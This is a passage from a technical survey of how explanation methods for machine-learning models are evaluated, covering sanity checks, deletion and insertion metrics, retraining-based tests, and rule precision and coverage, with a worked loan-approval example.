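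This inference can fail because the data determine which feature *should* decide the label, not which one the network uses. Lee and colleagues give an example using images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, fell on the object. When some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, the share dropped to around 50%. They conclude that the network had learned to use the background. If so, the methods correctly assigned less attribution to the object, but an experimenter who treated the object as the right answer would have given them lower scores.

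Balancing the backgrounds removes that shortcut, but even then only about 70% of the attribution fell on the object for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers are freer to draw on distant parts of an image. The attribution methods might equally be less accurate for transformers, and the score can't distinguish these two possibilities.

The same difficulty arises with language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with one fixed token whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. They also made a second version that gave that reply more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The best method, removing one token at a time, scored 1.000 for attributing the reply to the trigger word on the second version, but 0.078 on the first. Integrated gradients scored lowest on both, with 0.040 and −0.006. The five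 methods ranked in the same order on both models, so the test may be more useful for comparing methods than for grading any one of them.

OpenXAI's synthetic data have a related limit. Its generator draws clusters of points for which the correct attributions can be derived mathematically if the model is the most accurate one possible. Lee and colleagues point out that a trained model may be less accurate than that. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute one precaution to Fan and colleagues, which is to test only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This reduces the risk, but a model can still be confidently right for the wrong reason.

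The gap is wider still when the answer comes from people, as it does in 69 of the papers that Dembinsky and colleagues list for such comparisons. People might, for instance, outline the object in a photo. If a network recognises boats by the water, a correct explanation highlights the water and scores badly, while a method that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well because photographers tend to put the object there. Such a plausibility score is evidence of correctness only if separate evidence shows that the network uses what people marked.

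### Rules and surrogates

More than one rule can correctly explain the same decision. The loan applicant's approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, {A} and {B}, so a fair white-box check has to accept a rule based on either.

A surrogate that covers the whole model has more possible right answers. A decision tree that checks income and then savings makes the same decisions as one that checks savings first, and so does the rule "refuse if neither A nor B, otherwise approve". Dembinsky and colleagues found no metric that compares surrogates with a known answer. They suggest that this is probably because it is hard to name one of several equivalent surrogates as the truth. An experimenter could compare decisions instead of wording, but that would only measure fidelity. An experimenter could also check only whether the conditions mention the features that the known model uses, but then the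 wrong rule "if A or B, refuse" would pass along with all the correct versions above.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does not require knowing the correct explanation. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. The researchers explained a network's output for an image, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and explained the same image again. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. In the loan example, suppose the weights change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.7, so that account history now matters most. A method that still ranks income and savings first is not describing the model.

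The researchers scrambled the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In the independent version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

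They measured the change with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

Raw gradients and GradCAM passed the test. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like a raw gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

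Integrated gradients and input × gradient had mixed results. In their explanations for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of scrambling. The rank correlation with the original explanations stayed high when signs were ignored but, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the slopes are meaningless.

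In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. The raw gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, although this network had learned nothing general about digits. The researchers compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. The two were strikingly similar, so a viewer could easily mistake the edges of a bird for the network's reasons for recognising it.

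A correct method must pass the test, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, but an incorrect method can pass too. A method that computed perfect attributions and then reversed every sign would pass, because its output would depend on the weights just as much as the correct method's. A method that returned new random numbers each time would also pass.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe a complementary test, by Kindermans and colleagues, in which the explanation should stay the same. The experimenter shifts all the inputs by a constant and adjusts the first layer to cancel the shift. Nothing else in the network changes, so any change in the explanation is an error.

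### Objections and repairs

In 2018, Sundararajan and Taly objected to the mixed results for integrated gradients, arguing that the method passes if the signs are kept, since the sign is part of its explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on both kinds of data and found that the same methods could perform very differently when the model and task changed.

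Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task could explain the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit for that reason alone, and a trained network should respond to it as well. The two networks' saliency maps then look alike, and both may be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should use different parts of the image. One set of images combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. After training, the guided backpropagation map concentrated on the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both photos. In another set, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and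 the maps highlighted the object each network was trained to identify.

Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. The original result still matters for ordinary photos of one centred object, where the map may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model, but they worry that the test is too weak to choose between raw gradients and guided backpropagation, since both pass on well-designed tasks.

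*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why two kinds of test disagree. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly in tests that scramble the model's weights, yet they clearly beat raw gradients and integrated gradients in tests that blur the highest-ranked parts of an image and record the drop in the model's score. Binder and colleagues found that both the similarity measure and the scrambling contribute to the disagreement.

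The measure, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps consist of unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so raw gradients have an advantage that has nothing to do with correctness. The test can't separate the effect of scrambling from the noise that was there before.

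Scrambling from the top is a problem because it leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a correct explanation must leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues prove that if a single neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, the weaker group contributes more in at most about 3% of draws of the weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one of these, ResNet-34, scrambling a layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. A correct explanation should then change only a little, and a method could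 improve its test result by adding noise.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should give only a yes or no on whether the explanation depends on the weights, and should not rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge a weakness in the blurring test that revealed the contradiction, which is that it feeds the model unnatural images. However, the argument about noise follows from the formula and would hold without that test. They also suggest comparing only the parts of the explanation that scrambling ought to change, but found those parts hard to define for networks in general.

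Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which they developed further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input before comparing, which reduces the noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and the layer order altogether. It scrambles the whole network at once and calculates

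(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before,

where complexity is the entropy of the attributions, a measure of how irregularly their values are spread. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. The idea is that a trained network should have a focused explanation and a random network a disordered one.

Hedström and colleagues report that both versions make the test more reliable. Efficient MPRT deals with the noise problem, because a method that returns noise before and after scrambling scores about zero instead of getting a top score. But it assumes that correct explanations of trained networks are simple. If a network draws on many small details across an image, a correct explanation will be complex even before scrambling and will score poorly.

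### The test in current use

Researchers now use both the original test and its repaired form. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates how uncertain an explanation is, uses Efficient MPRT because the original takes so much computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers.

Some papers do not follow the advice to treat the test as a yes-or-no check. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to ranking explanation methods for climate science, uses the rank correlation averaged over all layers as a score. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a more interpretable image network, scrambles the network's layers from the top, finds low similarity, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". This interpretation is too strong, because low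 similarity shows only that the regions depend on the weights.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how much the scrambling procedure can affect the result. It uses Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, to test a method for explaining why a network places two items close together or far apart. Scrambling from the top gave correlations between −0.10 and 0.28, which suggests that the explanations depend heavily on the model. But scrambling only the fourth layer gave a correlation of 0.92. Either the method is insensitive to that layer, or the layer has little effect on the network's output and the explanation correctly stayed almost the same. An experimenter would need to measure the change in the output as well as the change in the explanation to tell which.

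## Deletion experiments: scoring attributions by removing features

A deletion test changes a model's input but not the model itself. The experimenter removes features that an explanation ranks as important, runs the model again and records how far the model's score falls. The test doesn't require knowing the right explanation in advance, so it works on any trained model.

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing value, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, often with the baseline value. Let x∖S be the input x with the features in the set S replaced. The drop in score is f(x) − f(x∖S). In the loan example, replacing both income and savings lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6.

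### Matching attributions to drops

In single deletion, the experimenter removes one feature at a time and compares the resulting drops in score with the attributions, usually by computing their correlation. Removing only A or only B leaves the loan applicant's score at 0.9, and removing only C lowers it to 0.7. The drops are 0, 0 and 0.2, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Their correlation is exactly −1, the worst possible result, although the Shapley values contain no error. Either income or savings can make up for the loss of the other, so removing just one has no effect. Attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2 would correlate perfectly with the drops, but an applicant who read them would conclude that income and savings contributed nothing.

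Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, allow several features to be removed together. Their faithfulness correlation is

corr ( Σ aᵢ , f(x) − f(x∖S) ),

where the sum runs over the features in S, and the correlation runs over sets S of one fixed size. With one feature per set, this is single deletion. The loan example has three sets of each size:

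| Removed | Sum of Shapley values | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correlation is exactly +1 for the three pairs and 0.71 over all six rows. The same attributions can thus get the worst or the best score, depending on how many features the experimenter removes at a time. Larger models have far too many feature sets to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

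Correlation also ignores scale, since multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced it with a squared error, which they call infidelity:

infidelity = E [ ( Σ Iᵢaᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over such changes. Σ Iᵢaᵢ is the drop that the attributions predict, f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that occurs, and lower values are better. The attribution aᵢ is here an effect per unit of change. (Removing a feature in the loan example changes it by exactly 1, so the effect per unit and the whole contribution are the same number.)

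The experimenter still has to choose the changes, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this choice determines which attributions come out best:

| What the experimenter changes | Attributions with the lowest infidelity | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| all features at once, to the baseline | any that satisfy the completeness axiom | any three numbers that sum to 0.8 |
| one feature at a time, to the baseline | the drops from single deletion | 0, 0, 0.2 |
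| one feature at a time, by a tiny amount | raw gradients | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| sets of features, with a particular weighting of set sizes | Shapley values | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |

If the experimenter removes features in pairs, the best attributions for the loan are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. They predict all three drops exactly, since 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. But the negative attribution would mean that a long account history counted against the applicant.

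A method may therefore have the lowest infidelity only because the experimenter tested it on the changes used to define it. Yeh and colleagues make use of this dependence by choosing changes that suit the data and deriving new attribution methods from them. For images, they remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the surrounding pixels remain.

### Removing features in order

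Incremental deletion uses only the ranking of the features. The experimenter removes the top-ranked feature, then the next one as well, and so on, recording the score at each step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarise the resulting curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ],

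where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and k runs from 0 to L. They then average over all test images. A larger AOPC means that the score fell sooner.

Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels by replacing them with random values. They removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest AOPC. Maps based on gradients did worst, and on one collection, SUN397, they did worse than removing squares in random order. The network had learned from a different collection, and the researchers suspect that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike its training images.

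Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead, so a lower value is better for deletion. They also use an insertion test, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance. For insertion, a larger area is better because the score should recover quickly.

In the loan example, A and B are interchangeable, so only three orders differ. Insertion here starts from the baseline applicant, who scores 0.1:

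| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The Shapley ranking, A, B, C, does best on deletion. The order A, C, B does best on insertion and worst on deletion. Savings can substitute for income, so the score falls quickly only when the two are removed one after the other. On insertion, the score rises faster when income is followed by a feature that adds new information.

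The early part of a deletion curve is evidence about correctness. If the model relied on the top-ranked features, removing features in ranked order should lower the score, with the biggest drops first. An insertion curve is better evidence about completeness, because its height after k features shows how much of the output those features account for by themselves. Restoring A and C returns the applicant's score to 0.9, while restoring A and B brings it only to 0.7, so an explanation limited to A and B would leave 0.2 unexplained.

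A deletion curve can start flat even when the ranking is correct, because removing A first has no effect while B remains. For the same reason, the result depends on how many features the experimenter removes. The order that starts with C scores better if the experimenter removes only one feature, and the order A, B, C scores better from two removals onwards.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black square, and so tests the model on inputs far from the image being explained. The paper also found that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Its own method does best on deletion, and RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, does well on insertion.

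RISE applies thousands of random masks to an image, records the model's score for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by its score. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photos, it did modestly better than LIME and GradCAM, with a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for GradCAM, and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.694 and 0.677. RISE has an advantage over GradCAM in the deletion test because both RISE and the test remove pixels by setting them to zero.

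### Scoring a named set

Some explanations just name the features that mattered. In language processing, such a set of words or sentences is known as a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a rationale R with two numbers:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the probability of the class the model chose for the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency is a loss, despite its name, so it should be low.

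Two rationales for the loan approval show how the numbers can conflict:

| Named features | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with them alone | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

{A, B} is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, while {A, C} is better by sufficiency. Both rankings are valid, because {A, B} contains everything that kept the applicant from a refusal, and {A, C} contains enough to produce the full score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

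Sufficiency tests completeness more directly, since a large loss means that the named features do not account for the output. Comprehensiveness depends on both correctness and completeness. The rationale {A} has a comprehensiveness of 0, and so would a rationale that named only car ownership, which the model ignores. A low value can therefore mean that the explanation is incorrect because it names something the model did not use, or that it is incomplete because it omits a substitute.

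An explanation can also do well on both metrics by naming every feature. For the loan, {A, B, C} has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency loss of 0. Only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly, so DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking of words at the average length of the rationales people marked in that dataset. They also report both metrics averaged over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

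Their results include a clear case of plausibility without correctness. In one dataset, a model reads reports of clinical trials and judges whether a treatment had an effect. Attention weights, the model's internal weights on words, agreed well with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 for random weights. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random weights, so removing the words the model weighted most barely changed its prediction. The model was poor at the task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that all rankings tend to look alike for poor models. On film reviews, where the model was accurate, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency loss of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

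Researchers still use both metrics to argue for new methods. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) rank features by how much their distributions differ between altered inputs that change the model's decision and altered inputs that don't. They report better results than established methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using two medical datasets. Gains on both are stronger evidence than a gain on only one, because an explanation can easily improve on one metric at the expense of the other.

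### Adding noise instead of removing

The benchmark OpenXAI uses a gentler change. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, define the prediction gap on important features (PGI) as the average size of the change in the model's predicted probability when they perturb the top-ranked features:

PGI = E | f(x) − f(x′) |,

where x′ is x with random noise from a bell curve added to the k top-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same quantity with noise on all the other features. A good ranking should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The details vary between studies: *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that PGI can refer to one fixed set of important features or to an average over many sets.

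Agarwal and colleagues report these averages over 1,000 test cases for logistic regressions, one trained on home-equity credit data (HELOC) and one on census data about income:

| Ranking by | PGI, credit | PGU, credit | PGI, census | PGU, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random numbers | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| raw gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
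| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |

On the credit data, SHAP scores only slightly better than random numbers. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the test is biased towards raw gradients, as is OpenXAI's comparison with regression coefficients. If every feature gets the same amount of noise, a logistic regression responds most to the features with the largest coefficients, regardless of how much each feature contributed relative to a baseline.

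The amount of noise is another arbitrary setting. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 if the first of two features is above zero and ignores the second. At the point (2, 2), the correct explanation ranks the first feature higher. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would push that feature below zero about three times in 100,000, so PGI would be almost zero for the correct ranking and exactly zero for the wrong one. With a standard deviation of 2, the output would change 16% of the time. The paper argues that an experimenter can tune the noise only by knowing which explanation to expect. It also finds that PGI is unstable when the noise is large.

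### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

Deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as photos with blacked-out patches, sentences with missing words, or loan applications with impossible combinations of answers. A model's output on such inputs can be nearly arbitrary. When the score falls, the experimenter cannot tell whether it fell because the model lost evidence it was using or because the input is unusual. This was one reason Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned experiments for axioms.

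A replacement can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may confidently identify an oval patch of an image as a balloon if it appears on a plain background. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. They kept constant values for deletion, where they say the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. That aim is questionable, because a ranking that happens to remove pixels in a confusing pattern would score well whether or not it describes the original decision.

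Comparing each method with a random ranking helps, since both sets of inputs are damaged, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because the kind of damage differs. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by a noisy map leaves scattered holes, while using a smooth map removes solid blocks, and one pattern may be much less like the network's training data than the other.

### Retraining on the damaged data

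In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) used a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains networks on images with pixels removed so that such images are familiar when the networks are tested. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the method found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They used ImageNet and two smaller collections, of birds and of food, and trained five networks for each setting.

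A network retrained and tested on ImageNet images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still classified about 64% of the test images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task. If the accuracy of a network trained only on intact images drops sharply on the altered ones, a large part of the reason must be that it was never trained on images like them.

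Rankings from raw gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random ones. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over many noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants clearly beat random rankings, one that squares the attributions before averaging them and another, VarGrad, that uses their variance.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests an attribution on a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose a bank's model uses income, and an attribution correctly ranks income first. Removing income from the data and retraining gives a new model, which may learn to use car ownership instead because car owners tend to have steady incomes. If it does, accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. Conversely, a method could score well by highlighting pixels that are informative about the label but that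 the original network ignored.

Hooker and colleagues recognise the difference between the models. They argue that if accuracy falls more than it does with random removal, this is good evidence that the method found useful inputs. If accuracy doesn't fall, other inputs may just carry the same information. If they are right, ROAR can support a method but is weak evidence against one. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness metrics because it changes the model, whereas the other metrics compare the outputs of a fixed one. DeYoung and colleagues note that their averaged scores resemble ROAR but reuse the existing model.

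### Repairs with less retraining

Another approach is to replace the removed features with realistic values. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a network that fills the missing regions with plausible content. For a loan application, software might infer the missing savings from the applicant's other answers. The inputs then look normal, but the filling may restore what the experimenter wanted to remove. If most people with a steady income also have savings, the software will usually put the savings back, and the score won't fall even for a model that depends on savings alone. According to Sarpong and Commey, inferring a feature from the others and replacing it without regard to them give the same result only when the features are independent.

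Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise. The method then looks bad on ROAR because it located the bird precisely. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. ROAD needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. It also makes the results more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. Averaging neighbours makes sense for pixels but has no obvious counterpart for the columns of a credit application.

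F-Fidelity is a compromise between retraining the model and testing it unchanged. (The "F" stands for fine-tuned, and the metric is unrelated to the fidelity of surrogates.) Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *F-Fidelity*, briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen features masked. Since no explanation guides the masking, the copy cannot learn the shapes that a particular method removes, and the same copy can be used to test every method. During the test, the experimenter removes only a random part of the features that the explanation ranks highly, so that no test input has more features masked than the training inputs did.

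To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues degraded good explanation methods by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. Its copy of the model is closer to the original than ROAR's new networks are, but it is still a different model. Training with savings randomly missing encourages a model to rely on substitutes for savings, and a deletion test is particularly sensitive to substitutes.

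*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a different approach, called AXE. It uses nearest-neighbour models, which predict the output for a case from the outputs for similar cases, to test whether the features an explanation ranks as important separate the model's predictions. In the example with two features, the first separates the predictions and the second doesn't, so AXE scores the correct explanation higher, with no noise to tune. AXE can fail when features are correlated. If a postcode closely tracks income, it will separate the predictions of an income-based model almost as well as income does, and an explanation that names the postcode will look correct.

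### Controls for a deletion study

A raw deletion score means little without the score of a random ranking on the same model and data. In the *ERASER* experiments, the sufficiency loss of random rankings varied by dataset, from below zero to 0.487. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their random results over ten runs, which is sensible because a single random ranking can score well by chance. In the loan example, the average over all six orders is 0.63 for both deletion and insertion. The Shapley ranking beats that average on deletion, with 0.57, but only equals it on insertion. Judged by insertion alone, exact Shapley values would look no better than a random ranking.

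Experimenters should also repeat the test with several replacement values. Suppose the bank replaces missing answers with those of an applicant who has only savings. Replacing A and B now leaves the savings in place, so the score stays at 0.9 and the comprehensiveness of {A, B} falls from 0.6 to 0. The comprehensiveness of {A, C} is still 0.2, so the ranking of the two explanations reverses. Sarpong and Commey list common choices of reference, including zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, and references suited to the data type, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. If a method scores higher than the others under only one of these, the result may depend more on the replacement than on the explanation.

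Finally, to reconstruct the experiment, a reader needs to know the replacement values, how many features the experimenter removed at each step, when removal stopped, and whether the model was retrained. The reader also needs to know which output the experimenter measured, since removing C changes the applicant's score but not the decision.

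## Agreement counts and logical checks: scoring rules

A rule predicts the model's output for every input it applies to, so an experimenter can test it by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs. This test avoids the question of how to remove a feature. The experimenter still has to choose which inputs to check, and much of the dispute over rule-based explanations is about that choice.

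### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Let f be the model, g a surrogate or rule set that gives an output for every input, and r a single rule with the stated output c. For inputs z drawn from some distribution,

fidelity(g) = P[ g(z) = f(z) ]

precision(r) = P[ f(z) = c, given that r applies to z ]

coverage(r) = P[ r applies to z ].

In the loan example, suppose that all eight possible applicants are equally likely. The bank approves six of them.

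| Explanation | Applies to | Model agrees on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| if A, approve | 4 | 4 | precision 100%, coverage 50% |
| if C, approve | 4 | 3 | precision 75%, coverage 50% |
| approve if A, otherwise refuse | 8 | 6 | fidelity 75% |
| approve if A, approve if B, otherwise refuse | 8 | 8 | fidelity 100% |

The rule "if C, approve" fails for the applicant who has only a long account history. The surrogate that checks only income wrongly refuses the two applicants who have savings but no steady income.

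A precision of 75% is no better than that of "approve everyone", which has 100% coverage, so knowing C does not help predict the decision. "Approve everyone" also has a fidelity of 75%, the same as the surrogate that checks income. Like deletion scores, these figures mean little without a comparison with a trivial alternative.

Precision, the share of a rule's predictions that are true of the model, is a limited measure of correctness. Coverage, the share of inputs for which the rule predicts an output, is closer to completeness. Fidelity mixes the two. In "approve if A, otherwise refuse", every error comes from the second half, which fills in for a missing rule about savings. The 75% fidelity score alone doesn't show that the explanation needs an addition rather than a correction.

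The terms also vary between papers. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports precision and coverage as the "fidelity metrics" of rule-based methods and uses deletion experiments to measure the fidelity of attributions.

### How Anchors finds a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) is the best-known method for explaining one output with one rule. Given an input, it searches for a rule that applies to that input and has a precision of at least τ, usually 95%. If several rules qualify, it selects the one with the largest coverage. The result resembles a minimal sufficient reason, but allows a small share of exceptions.

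The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds conditions one at a time from the feature values of the input being explained. For the loan applicant, the empty rule has a precision of 75%. Adding A or B raises this to 100%, while adding C leaves it at 75%. The search can therefore stop at "if A, approve" or "if B, approve", which have equal coverage.

For a real model, computing the exact precision would take too many queries, so Anchors estimates it by sampling. With tabular data, it holds the rule's features fixed, copies all the other features from one random row of a validation dataset, and runs the model on the result. With text, it replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech.

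Choosing between candidate rules is then like choosing between slot machines with unknown payout rates, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. At each step, the algorithm draws one more sample for the rule with the best estimate so far and one for the rival with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. Before accepting a rule, it keeps sampling until

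P[ precision(r) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.05. It carries ten candidates forward at each length, so one poor early choice does not ruin the search, and it drops any candidate whose coverage is already lower than that of the best acceptable rule. Extra conditions can never increase coverage. An acceptable rule always exists, because a rule that lists every feature value of the input has perfect precision, though hardly any coverage.

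Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets, covering income, the rearrest of released prisoners (recidivism), and online lending. On each they trained a logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. They generated rules on validation data and scored them on separate test data. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and fell below 95% only for two of the recidivism models. Average coverage ranged from 28.6% down to 1.1% for the recidivism network, where a typical rule applied to about one person in ninety and so, though accurate, accounted for little of the model's behaviour.

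### Searching every input for exceptions

A test set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked Anchors' rules against every possible input. They translated boosted-tree models, with 50 trees per class, into logical constraints. For each rule, they then used a solver to search for a combination of feature values that satisfies the rule but gets a different output. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is correct.

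They explained every distinct row of five datasets. They repaired each rule that failed into a minimal sufficient reason and removed any superfluous conditions from the rules that held.

| Dataset | Distinct inputs | Anchors' rules with an exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
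| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The rule lengths suggest that Anchors' failures on German credit come from using too few conditions. Anchors typically stops at two there, while a guaranteed rule needs about nine. On the lending data, where nearly all of Anchors' rules hold, a guaranteed rule is hardly longer than an Anchors rule.

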